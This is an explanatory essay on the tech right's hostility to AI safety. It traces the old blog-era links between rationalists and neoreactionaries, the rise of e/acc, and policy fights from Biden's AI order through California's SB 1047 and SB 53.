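# The Tech Right's Hostility to AI Safety and the Claim That the Two Are One Movement

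## Who are the tech right, and what did they share with AI safety online?

The tech right is a loose group of American technology investors, founders and officials who backed Donald Trump in the 2024 election or serve in his second administration, and want technology to develop quickly and with light regulation. Its best-known members include Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and David Sacks, an investor whom Trump made his "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency. Many in the group are hostile to AI safety, the research and advocacy intended to stop advanced AI from causing catastrophe, including a loss of human control over it.

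Several figures on the tech right have ties to neoreaction, an anti-democratic school of thought that began on blogs in the late 2000s. The neoreactionaries of those years read and argued with the people who founded AI safety. Some critics conclude from this history that AI safety and the far right belong to a single ideological movement. Much of the evidence on who these groups were and how much they had in common comes from about 2007 to 2014.

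### The movements

AI safety grew out of enthusiasm for AI. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, a primer for journalists, traces it to the Extropians, a mailing list of the 1990s whose members hoped that technology would free people from their biological limits. Eliezer Yudkowsky joined as a teenager. In 1998 he declared that reaching the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence outruns the human kind, was the "Interim Meaning of Life", and the sooner the better. By 2001 he was asking how anyone could make such a machine benevolent, a problem he called Friendly AI, and he never found an answer that satisfied him. (Justen works at a journalism centre that takes money from a large AI safety funder, and discloses the fact.)

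The rationalist community formed largely around Yudkowsky's writing on how to reason well. He and the economist Robin Hanson were the main contributors to Overcoming Bias, a group blog that started in November 2006. In March 2009 Yudkowsky used his posts there to found a forum, LessWrong. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander became a regular contributor and started his own blog, Slate Star Codex, around 2013. This chronology comes from the EA Forum, the discussion site of the neighbouring effective altruism movement.

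Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. The movement began among Oxford philosophers, took its name in 2011 and focused at first on global poverty. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of its largest foundation, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wrote a cutting critique of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012, and the foundation made AI risk an official focus only in 2016. It has since put more than $530 million into the cause, according to Justen. Its money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

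Neoreaction began with Curtis Yarvin, a software engineer who started the blog Unqualified Reservations in 2007 under the name Mencius Moldbug. Yarvin held that democracy had failed. He wanted small states whose rulers would have full powers and run them like companies, and whose residents could leave if dissatisfied. He called universities, the press and the civil service "the Cathedral" because he thought that together they enforced progressive opinion like an established church. The philosopher Nick Land named these ideas the "Dark Enlightenment" and combined them with his own accelerationism, the view that nothing should slow capitalism and technology. Other neoreactionaries wanted older forms of government. Alexander, in *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ* (2013), described the movement as favouring traditional monarchy and an ethno-nationalist state, and counted at least three rival plans for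 government within it: feudal monarchy, absolute monarchy and the state as corporation.

### Shared blogs, 2007 to 2014

Yarvin first argued with the rationalists over futarchy, Hanson's proposal that governments use betting markets to choose policy. Traders would bet on how well the country would do under policy A and, separately, under policy B. The government would adopt the policy that traders expected to work better and cancel the bets on the other. Yarvin attacked the idea on his blog, and Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias with *Reply to Moldbug*. He called the critique "confused and rambling" but credited Yarvin with "passion and potential". In January 2010 the two debated in person at the Foresight Conference, a gathering of people interested in nanotechnology and AI.

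Yarvin wrote up the evening in *The Hanson-Moldbug debate* (2010). He had argued that a market chooses well only if its traders understand the matter and gain nothing from the choice itself. A trader who could make more from a bad policy than it costs to push the odds would push them, he said, and nobody can measure either sum for a whole government. Hanson had a theoretical model, laboratory experiments and examples of real markets in which manipulation had failed, but Yarvin saw these as just a list of cases in which cheating happened not to pay.

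Yarvin wrote, though, that he and Hanson "agreed fervently" that the government of the day made bad decisions. Hanson concluded that new mechanisms were worth trying, starting small, with markets on whether a company should dismiss its chief executive. Yarvin wanted no more mechanisms and proposed restoring the old "aristocratic and/or monarchical" system. He said that fixing the government this way would be quite easy.

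Yarvin was on friendly terms with Hanson, whom he called "just too nice a guy", and the company was mixed. At lunch on the Sunday, Yarvin asked two nanotechnology researchers what was holding their field back, and one said money. Hanson and Yudkowsky spent their lunch arguing about AI. According to *Foresight 2010*, a post on a stock-market speculator's blog (Peter, 2010), they disagreed over whether future minds would have many different goals, as in a society of uploaded humans, or a single set, as in Yudkowsky's plans for Friendly AI.

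The number of ordinary readers the blogs shared is harder to establish. In *Geeks for Monarchy*, an early TechCrunch article on neoreaction, Finley (2013) placed neoreactionaries on LessWrong and on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, but added that they "aren't exactly rampant in the tech industry". In LessWrong's annual survey for 2012, 30 of 1,195 respondents, or 2.5 per cent, chose "Reactionary" from a list of political labels, while 36.3 per cent chose "Progressive" and 23.5 per cent "Libertarian". On a further question about politics, *2012 Survey Results* lists 19 "Moldbuggians" and 29 "futarchists", so Hanson's scheme had slightly more declared followers than Yarvin. In *2014 Survey Results*, 29 of 1,503 respondents, or 1.9 per cent, called themselves neoreactionary.

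The respondents were volunteers describing themselves, and about half of those in 2012 only read the site and never posted. The figures therefore don't measure how much of the discussion came from neoreactionaries, and a small group that comments often can influence a forum. Still, the proportion of respondents who identified as neoreactionary was low and did not grow.

Neoreactionaries were a tiny part of LessWrong, but the site probably mattered a good deal to neoreaction. In *What Ever Happened To Neoreaction?*, written ten years after he first met the movement, Alexander put its total size at "a few hundred very online people". He didn't base this guess on a count, but if it is anywhere near right, the thirty or so neoreactionaries on LessWrong were a noticeable part of the whole movement.

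At least one person went from AI safety into neoreaction. Michael Anissimov had been media director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, and had co-organised the Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, from 2009 to 2012, according to LessWrong's *Michael Anissimov*. By 2013 he was defending something close to feudal monarchy on More Right, a neoreactionary blog whose title plays on LessWrong's. Eruditorum Press' *Neoreaction, Rationalism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky*, an essay by a hostile critic, names Anissimov and Alexander among its evidence that rationalists "intersect with neoreaction somewhat heavily", though Alexander is a much weaker example. The essay arrives at "heavily" by defining rationalists loosely, to include more or less anyone who has written about Yudkowsky.

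### The case against neoreaction

In 2013, Alexander made the case for neoreaction as persuasively as he could, a practice rationalists call steelmanning, in an essay called "Reactionary Philosophy In An Enormous, Planet-Sized Nutshell". That October he published *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ*, a rebuttal of about 30,000 words to the positions neoreactionaries actually held, chiefly those of Yarvin and Anissimov.

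Much of the rebuttal consists of checking numbers. Anissimov had cited crime, suicide, debt and unhappiness as evidence that modern society was in severe decline. Alexander replied that if progressive ideas were to blame, the decline should be long and appear in many countries, because neoreactionaries believed those ideas had been advancing throughout the West since the French Revolution or earlier. He found no such decline. The American suicide rate fell by about a fifth between 1960 and 2002, and the British rate peaked in 1905. Happiness had risen in 19 of the 26 countries with long records. Yarvin liked to quote a Victorian author on how safe English streets were in the 1870s, but the murder rate in Victorian England was generally between one and two per 100,000 people, and the British rate was 1.2 when Alexander wrote.

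Alexander acknowledged some of the FAQ's faults in a note he added in March 2014. He wrote that he no longer endorsed all of it, and that neoreactionaries had reasonably complained that he treated them all as followers of Anissimov. Eruditorum Press complained that the FAQ got lost in details and compared it unfavourably with his sympathetic summary. The criticism has some merit, because a generous summary can win an idea new readers, and Alexander worried that he had "done too good a job" of it. But it is a criticism of his tactics, and doesn't change his opinion of monarchy.

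In *What Ever Happened To Neoreaction?* Alexander asked whether engaging with neoreaction had been worth the effort, and tentatively concluded that it had not. Neoreactionaries took his attention for sympathy and spent years in his comment section. Their enemies also took him for a sympathizer and harassed him for it. Neoreaction "went nowhere", and Alexander's main explanation is that it chose the wrong kind of conservatism. Neoreactionaries thought left-wing demagogues could easily sway ordinary people, who therefore needed competent elites to govern them. Then in 2016 Trump won by setting ordinary people against elites. Young people who wanted a more scandalous conservatism than the Republican Party's joined the alt-right, which was populist and communicated in jokes.

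He thinks better movements took up the ideas worth having. People who admired the great building projects of the 1950s could join the campaign for more housing, or progress studies, whose members study why such projects became so slow and expensive. The liberal counterpart to Yarvin's competing statelets is the charter city, which a government sets up on a small part of its land for a company to develop. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement whose members want AI developed as fast as possible, adopted a milder form of Land's accelerationism.

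Alexander's verdict that neoreaction "went nowhere" fits the movement better than it fits Yarvin, its founder, whose reach it understates. Alexander also has reasons to prefer to see the movement as small and dead, given how much trouble it caused him. Yarvin kept writing, and Alexander noticed that he had begun to praise democracy because voters could use it to install a strong leader, which is close to his old idea adapted to the Trump era. In another essay, *Moldbug Sold Out*, Alexander accused him of abandoning his inventive schemes of the late 2000s, which Alexander had found interesting if unrealistic. JD Vance, now vice president, had already cited Yarvin during his 2022 Senate campaign, and Andreessen has called Yarvin a friend.

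### Venues, patrons and beliefs

People who say that AI safety and neoreaction have shared origins may mean that the two used the same venues, had the same patrons, or held the same beliefs. The evidence for each is quite different, and shared beliefs matter most to the claim that the two form one movement.

There is little dispute that neoreactionaries and rationalists shared venues. Neoreactionaries wrote on LessWrong and filled Alexander's comment section, and Yarvin shared a stage with Hanson. But these were mostly open forums where anyone could register, and the rationalists made a point of debating people they disagreed with, so the two groups may have shared venues for years because they were arguing.

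Both groups had a patron in Peter Thiel, the PayPal co-founder, who gave money to AI safety and invested in Tlon, Yarvin's software company. Yudkowsky introduced him to the founders of the AI company DeepMind at an afterparty for the 2010 Singularity Summit, one of the summits Anissimov helped to organise, and Justen reports that Thiel made the first major investment in the company within weeks. So the claim holds for Thiel and for the early years. The far larger sums that turned AI safety into a profession came later, from Moskovitz.

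The record is thinnest on shared beliefs. Both groups prized intelligence, expected technology to transform the world and thought official institutions reasoned less well than they claimed to. Neoreactionaries use the phrase "human biodiversity" for the claim that races differ by nature in traits such as intelligence, and the LessWrong survey of 2014 asked respondents to rate their agreement with it from 1 to 5. The average in *2014 Survey Results* is 2.93, just below the midpoint. Some who picked the middle may have had no opinion or not known the phrase, but the average still shows far more openness to the idea than one would expect from a readership that was 1.9 per cent neoreactionary. A defence of the rationalists that cites the neoreactionary share should therefore mention this average too.

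The groups disagreed sharply about how a country should be governed, and the site's readers held views that fit poorly with support for an ethno-nationalist king. *2012 Survey Results* reports that respondents who gave a result from the Political Compass, an online quiz, averaged −5 on its authority axis, which runs from −10 (most libertarian) to 10 (most authoritarian). In 2014, readers rated immigration 4 out of 5 and feminism 3.67, and about two-thirds called themselves liberal or social democratic.

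They also disagreed about AI. According to Alexander, Land was openly excited about robots killing all humans, which AI safety exists to prevent. Concern about AI was far from universal even on LessWrong. In a 2012 survey, only 13.5 per cent of respondents named unfriendly AI as the disaster most likely to wipe out over 90 per cent of humanity before 2100, and more named an engineered pandemic or environmental collapse. But those who did worry about AI, especially Yudkowsky, had nothing to learn about it from neoreaction.

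### A coalition with other members

The tech right is a different and much broader group than the neoreactionaries. Justen traces its outlook to e/acc, which began on Twitter in late 2022. The anonymous account that popularised e/acc argued from thermodynamics that the universe favours civilisations that capture more energy, and that AI is the next step. Andreessen and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, spread milder versions, and the tech right absorbed the general attitude as much of Silicon Valley moved towards Trump. The tech right usually objects that AI rules would give the government too much power, protect the biggest companies from smaller rivals and delay discoveries that could save lives. A person can believe all of that without having any view on monarchy, and many members of the tech right were never neoreactionaries. Alexander does see a debt to Land, but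 he thinks e/acc mainly kept the glamour of the word "accelerationism". It dropped the racial theories and said little about the robots.

The tech right also shares Trump's coalition with a populist right that is nationalist and often religious, distrusts technology companies, and worries about jobs, children and the family. The populist right's leading voice on AI is Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Bannon once admired Yarvin's writing but later came to see him as an enemy. In 2025, Bannon fought Sacks over attempts to stop the states from regulating AI.

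## How did the two sides come apart before the 2024 election?

The two sides split over a little more than two years, beginning in May 2022, when a few anonymous Twitter users announced effective accelerationism. By July 2024 Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, had endorsed Trump and named AI policy among their reasons. For most of that time the quarrel was between people who worked in the same industry, often in the same city, and it didn't follow party lines; Andreessen had donated to Democrats for years.

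### A rival to effective altruism

An account called Beff Jezos, a play on the name of Amazon's founder, introduced the name e/acc in a tweet in May 2022, a few months before the late-2022 date given in Justen's primer. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, the reception was mixed, and several people asked what e/acc was. Three other pseudonymous accounts helped launch e/acc. Forbes revealed in December 2023 that the man behind Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

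The name "effective accelerationism" (e/acc) mocks effective altruism by imitating it. Supporters of e/acc believe that technology and growth do more good than charity, and that anyone who slows them down does harm.

The founders explained their reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* in July 2022. They began with the physicist Jeremy England's proposal that matter with an outside source of energy tends to rearrange itself to absorb more of that energy and give it off as heat. They concluded that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more usable energy and turns it into entropy (roughly, disorder). Living things do this better than rocks, and intelligent living things do it better still. The founders saw companies and states as larger organisms made of many minds, with markets directing resources to the ones most useful to civilisation. They considered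 capitalism a form of intelligence and thought people should help it go faster.

The founders drew their case against regulation from biology. The geneticist Ronald Fisher showed that a population's average fitness rises faster the more its members differ in fitness. The founders applied this to economies, arguing that a government that regulates a new technology reduces the variety of things people try, so society adapts more slowly. They also argued that officials have only simple models of a chaotic system and can't know what their rules will do.

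The physics supports much less than the founders concluded from it. The theorem behind England's proposal compares the probability of a process with that of the same process running backwards, and the ratio grows exponentially with the entropy produced. That explains why spilt milk never flows back into the jug. It doesn't show which of two possible futures is more likely, and it has no bearing on which is better. A reader made the second point in a comment on the essay, writing that a doctor could refuse to treat your mother's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her nutrients should feed younger living things. The founders had used that phrase for what they aimed to follow. They also wrote of "having faith" in the process, and they never argued that what the universe favours is good for anybody.

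The founders of e/acc disagreed with AI safety about more than regulation. Like Yudkowsky, they expected machines far more intelligent than people, but he wanted human beings to survive them. The founders declared "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and thought that intelligence would have to leave the human body to reach the stars. They argued that we would not exist if our ancestors had feared every new branch of the evolutionary tree. When some people worried that machines without consciousness might replace beings that have it, the founders replied that evolution would favour the conscious ones.

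In a footnote, the founders credit Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. The phrase "technocapital singularity," their term for what they hoped to bring nearer, comes from an essay he wrote in the 1990s. In another footnote, they praise the investor Balaji Srinivasan's "network states," which are self-governing communities that would compete for members and capital. Yarvin's competing statelets are similar, but the founders don't mention him.

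This had little effect in the summer of 2022. It gave a few people who were tired of warnings about AI a name for themselves and an opponent, which was then rich and well regarded.

### FTX and the two open letters

Effective altruism's best-known donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. By the autumn of 2022, his Future Fund had committed around $160 million in grants, and AI safety was one of its main causes. FTX went bankrupt that November, after a rush of withdrawals revealed that billions of dollars of customers' deposits had gone to his trading firm. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

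AI safety groups lost money they had been counting on, and the damage to their reputation probably lasted longer. Many people outside Silicon Valley first heard of effective altruism through Bankman-Fried's rise and fall, as Molly White, a critic of the cryptocurrency industry, observed in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*. (White regards both effective altruism and e/acc as a thin cover for the industry's usual impulses.) The fraud was some evidence of poor judgement in a movement that had celebrated Bankman-Fried, though it had no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. Opponents of AI safety kept using it against the movement.

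OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after the bankruptcy, and AI safety soon turned from a research subject into a set of political demands. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio were among those who signed. Yudkowsky refused because he thought the letter asked for too little. In Time magazine he called for an international ban on large training runs and said governments should be willing to enforce it by bombing data centres that broke it.

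The second letter was a single sentence. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed again, joined by Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The company heads' signatures made the statement much harder to dismiss as the opinion of a few eccentrics, but they also made investors in smaller companies suspicious. These investors wondered why the leading firms would call their own product a threat to humanity unless they expected to gain from the rules that followed.

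### Andreessen's two essays

Andreessen replied within a week with *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), an essay of about 7,000 words. He told the technology writer Ben Thompson that a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington and that he had to set people straight (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*). The essay opens with the benefits he expected, such as a patient tutor for every child and faster growth with higher wages, and then answers fears about AI one by one. He addressed extinction briefly, writing that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it will no more come alive and want to kill us than a toaster will.

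Andreessen wrote more about the people who disagreed. He divided them into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the danger, and "Bootleggers", who stand to profit from regulation, after the two groups that gained from Prohibition in America. He thought that anyone paid a salary or grant to warn about AI was probably a bootlegger. The believers, he said, had formed an apocalypse cult, with wealthy donors who had until recently included Bankman-Fried. One link in this passage leads to a LessWrong post about its author's experiences at and around Yudkowsky's institute. So Andreessen knew he was attacking the rationalists in particular, and he used their public self-criticism as evidence against them.

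Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated Andreessen's essay, doesn't think there is any plausible scenario in which AI kills everyone. But he complained that Andreessen had promised to judge the argument that it could on its merits, and then insulted the people who support it. He also noticed that Andreessen changes his description of AI to suit his argument, calling it infinitely compassionate when it teaches children and mere code when someone asks whether it could do harm.

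Researchers who feared losing control of AI had long used "alignment" for the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its designers intend. Andreessen wrote that "AI alignment" was the new name for worries about hate speech and misinformation. He knew that the people worried about extinction were a separate group and resented the mix-up, but he still presented alignment as a continuation of social media companies' "trust and safety" work, and told readers not to let "the thought police" suppress AI. Conservatives had been fighting those companies over censorship for years, so even those who had never heard of Yudkowsky now had a reason to oppose him.

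By the time Andreessen published his second essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, in October 2023, he had adopted e/acc as a label. 404 Media noted that he had put "e/acc" in his Twitter handle and that the essay linked to two of the movement's leaders. In the essay, he strongly advocated accelerationism, which he defined as the deliberate propulsion of technological development (Andreessen, 2023). He wrote that AI could prevent so many deaths that slowing it down was "a form of murder".

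Under the heading "The Enemy", he described a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life. His list of names for this campaign begins with "existential risk", the usual term for threats to humanity's survival, and also includes "sustainability", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics". He said his enemies were bad ideas, not bad people. But he treated the fear of extinction as another form of an old hostility to progress. That description fits Yudkowsky poorly, because as a teenager Yudkowsky wanted the Singularity as soon as possible.

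Andreessen ended his manifesto with a list of 56 "patron saints", whose work he recommended in place of footnotes. The list includes Land, but not Yarvin. It also includes Beff Jezos and Bayeslord, two of e/acc's founders, and Filippo Marinetti, the Italian Futurist who later helped write the Fascist manifesto. Andreessen had adapted a passage by Marinetti about beauty and struggle. Most of the others are economists, scientists and writers with no connection to the far right, such as Adam Smith, Ada Lovelace and Bertrand Russell.

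Andreessen took the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land to describe how markets and technology reinforce each other. But he insisted that the machine "works for us" and may be the most pro-human thing there is. This view differs sharply from Land's, and from Verdon's indifference to whether intelligence stays human. The manifesto is good evidence that Andreessen had read and admired Land, but weak evidence that he shared Land's politics, since he wrote that techno-optimists could be on the left or the right.

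### Biden's order and the firing of Sam Altman

Two weeks later, on 30 October 2023, Biden signed an executive order on AI. Much of it directed federal agencies to study or prepare for the effects of AI on jobs, civil rights and security. Its main rule for companies required those that trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to tell the government about the training and share the results of their safety tests. No one was then known to have trained a model with that many operations.

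Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, later called this the closest the administration came to regulation. In The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025), he said that it affected only the top few companies, and that some of their chief executives said complying took one day of an employee's work. He also said the companies had not known it was coming and weren't all pleased, so the story that they had asked for it was "simply not true".

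Start-up investors worried more about what might come next. The order also told officials to examine "open-weight" models, whose developers publish the numbers that make up the trained system so that anyone can run or alter it. Small companies often build on these models. Within days, Andreessen, Horowitz and others wrote to Biden to warn against restricting them. In July 2024 the administration published its conclusion that there was not yet enough evidence to justify restrictions.

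Biden's executive order on AI made AI safety a presidential policy that Republicans could promise to undo. In December 2023, Trump told a crowd in Iowa that he would cancel the order on his first day back in office. He complained about censorship and did not mention the risk of human extinction.

Between the order and that speech, on 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. OpenAI had begun as a non-profit, and its board had no duty to make money for investors, so that it could put the public's interests first. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the four directors who had removed him, lost their seats. Both had ties to effective altruism.

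The evidence suggests that OpenAI's directors fired Altman because they no longer trusted him, not because they feared the company's product. Emmett Shear, who ran the company for part of that week, said the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. Toner later said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Lawyers who reviewed the firing for OpenAI attributed it to a breakdown in trust. But many people in Silicon Valley concluded that effective altruists had tried to destroy the industry's most valuable start-up because they feared its product. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI and a Democratic donor, publicly blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism.

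The suspicion persisted after these explanations. In Citation Needed, White credits the episode with bringing the phrase "effective accelerationism" into the mainstream. FTX had made effective altruists look gullible or dishonest, and after the firing, investors could also see them as a direct threat to their investments. A month later, Andreessen Horowitz announced that its partners would start donating to politicians they believed advanced technology.

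### The fight over SB 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047 was the first serious attempt to write the AI safety movement's demands into American law. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. One of its official sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement.

The final version covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train, as well as some altered versions of those models if the alteration cost more than $10 million. Before training such a model, a developer had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and make sure it could shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or help to cause "critical harm", and take reasonable care to prevent that. Critical harm meant mass casualties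 or at least $500 million in damage, for example from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure. Developers also had to hire outside auditors and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and they could not punish whistleblowers. The state's attorney general could sue those who broke the rules.

Some opponents made false claims about the bill. Y Combinator, the start-up investor led by Garry Tan, warned that software developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. No version of the bill allowed this. Earlier drafts required developers to certify certain statements under penalty of perjury, so a developer who knowingly lied to the state could have faced prison, but legislators removed the perjury penalty in August. Opponents also said that the bill would crush small start-ups, although few start-ups could spend $100 million on training one model. They also claimed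 that developers of open-weight models would have to shut down copies on other people's computers, which is impossible. Amendments had made clear that the duty applied only to copies the developer still controlled.

The third claim reflected a reasonable worry. A company that published its model could still face a lawsuit if someone else used it to cause a catastrophe, and nobody knew what a court would consider reasonable care. Some companies might have stopped publishing their best models to avoid the risk.

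Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, as did more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Musk backed it in August, a month after he endorsed Trump. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. So did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. The Democratic-controlled legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor, vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, when a smaller model in a risky setting could be just as dangerous.

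Even in the autumn of 2024, a person's party was a poor guide to their view of AI safety. The tech right's leading members had already chosen Trump, but their most effective allies against SB 1047 were Democrats.

### The White House meetings

Andreessen and Horowitz went to Washington in May 2024 to talk to Biden's officials and left convinced that the administration meant to take control of AI. They made the first part of their account public in July, on the podcast in which they endorsed Trump. They had met Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, but were offended that Biden would not see them. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* treats this grievance as the most telling part of the recording. Andreessen and Horowitz also said that when they objected that nobody can ban mathematics, officials replied that the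 government had made whole areas of physics secret in the nuclear age and could do the same again.

After the election, Andreessen told the more dramatic part of his story to the podcasters Joe Rogan and Bari Weiss. He said officials had told him not to fund AI start-ups because the government would allow only two or three large companies, working under its close control. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) quotes him calling the meetings "absolutely horrifying" and the young staff "radicalized" and "out for blood".

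No recording has settled what the officials said. TechCrunch pointed out that it was not known how the others remembered the meetings, and that Andreessen had published his views on AI regulation well before they took place. Buchanan's denial that the big companies had captured the administration was about the 2023 order, so it doesn't directly address Andreessen's account. When Weiss asked Altman about the story, he said he had been in rooms with the administration and other companies but had never heard of such a plan, according to TechCrunch. Altman had an obvious reason to deny it, since his company would presumably have been one of the few favoured, and by December Andreessen had an obvious motive for making Biden's policy sound as bad as possible.

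The administration's actions fit Altman's version better. It never tried to stop investors from funding AI companies, and two months after the meetings it declined to restrict open-weight models. But Andreessen need not have invented the conversation. In his interview with Buchanan, Klein described an argument then current around the administration that the most powerful models would eventually need regulation, which would be impossible if anyone could download and run them. Andreessen, who invests in start-ups, could easily have mistaken an official's speculation about that future for a decision, though this is a guess.

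The story was still circulating in 2026. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy site, reported that in March Sacks responded "True" to a clip of Andreessen telling it and added that Biden's AI staff had since gone to work for Anthropic. His agreement isn't independent evidence of what happened in the room.

### The endorsements

Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump on 16 July 2024, three days after Musk did. They recorded a 90-minute podcast to explain their decision to colleagues, friends and family. Fortune's *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (2024) reported that Horowitz called Trump the better candidate for "Little Tech", their name for start-ups, and apologised to his mother, who he expected would be angry. They argued that Biden's policies on AI and cryptocurrency had helped established companies at the expense of new ones, according to Axios' *Tech's billionaires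 warm to Trump* (2024), and both planned to donate to Trump's campaign. Techdirt considered their concern for small companies insincere, since Andreessen had sat on Meta's board for years.

AI was only one of Andreessen and Horowitz's reasons for backing Trump. Their firm had invested heavily in cryptocurrency, which Biden's regulators were pursuing in court, and Biden's proposal to tax the unrealised gains of the very rich alarmed Andreessen. Andreessen has also given a more personal explanation, reported in Bloomberg Law's *Marc Andreessen Bet Big on Trump to Ward Off Tech's Detractors* (2025), that his shift "crystallized" when Biden snubbed him at the White House. Horowitz was less loyal to Trump. In October he told his staff that he and his wife would make a "significant" donation to Kamala Harris, who had replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate, according to Carson and McBride's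 *Ben Horowitz will donate to Harris campaign after Trump support* (2024).

On the podcast the two men read out a passage on AI from the Republican platform, which the party had adopted the day before. In it, the party promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous" order, which it said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. Trump had made the same promise seven months earlier, so he can't have made it in exchange for the two men's endorsement. In place of the order, the party offered AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The passage did not mention catastrophic risk or the safety tests that companies would no longer have to share.

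## What arguments does the tech right make against AI safety, and do they hold?

The Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order without explaining why fears of an AI catastrophe were mistaken. Andreessen and Sacks have explained at length, in essays, posts and podcasts. They argue that AI rules protect large companies from small ones, give governments control over speech and computing, and let China overtake America. They also argue that nobody can test a forecast of extinction, while delay costs lives, and that a few rich donors manufactured the public's fear of AI. (Thiel has a religious argument that is largely his own.)

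Only the argument about testing bears directly on whether AI is dangerous. Someone could agree that regulation favours big companies and that China would ignore it and still expect people to lose control of AI.

### Regulatory capture

Andreessen's division of AI's critics into Baptists and bootleggers is based on the economist Bruce Yandle's 1983 observation that laws against selling alcohol on Sundays suited both groups. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers gained because their legal competitors had to close for the day. In his 2023 essay on the website of his firm, a16z, Andreessen argued that the Baptists in such movements are naive and the bootleggers cynical, so the bootleggers usually get the rules they want. He therefore expected the campaign to regulate AI to end in "regulatory capture, insulation from competition, the formation of a cartel".

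Andreessen's example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and he complains that the same banks are now much larger. One case can't show how often this happens. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, uses restaurants as a counterexample. Big chains probably find San Francisco's rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, but the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and customers are better off with food safety laws.

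Still, the worry is reasonable, and some people outside the tech right share it. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, a 2025 paper in *AI & Society* argues that powerful companies can exploit AI safety rules particularly easily. But Andreessen wrote that bootleggers use the Baptists as cover "even when the Baptists are right", so his model is a reason to write rules carefully, or to write fewer of them, but not a reason to think that AI is safe.

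Sacks made a more specific charge in October 2025, after Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a speech he had given in Berkeley. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) compares humanity to a child who is afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but Clark said that people who turn on the light now find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He called himself an optimist about how far the technology would go, but also "deeply afraid".

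Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). According to The Decoder, Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic and the administration agreed in many areas.

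Clark's speech is a poor example of what Sacks described. Clark didn't ask for licences or limits on who may build AI. He wanted AI companies to listen to unions, religious leaders and other people outside the industry. He also wanted the public to force companies, including his own, to share economic data, monitor their products' effects on children and mental health, and publish details of AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Clark's remark that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things" best supports Sacks. Clark expected a crisis and wanted policies ready for it. A suspicious reader could see this as a plan to exploit fear, but anyone who sincerely expected an emergency would also prepare for one.

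Much of the quarrel was about SB 53, which Newsom had signed that September as a milder successor to SB 1047. The law makes the largest AI developers publish their safety procedures and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Sacks a week after the attack in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed out that the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that Anthropic worked with tens of thousands of start-ups, so it had no reason to harm them.

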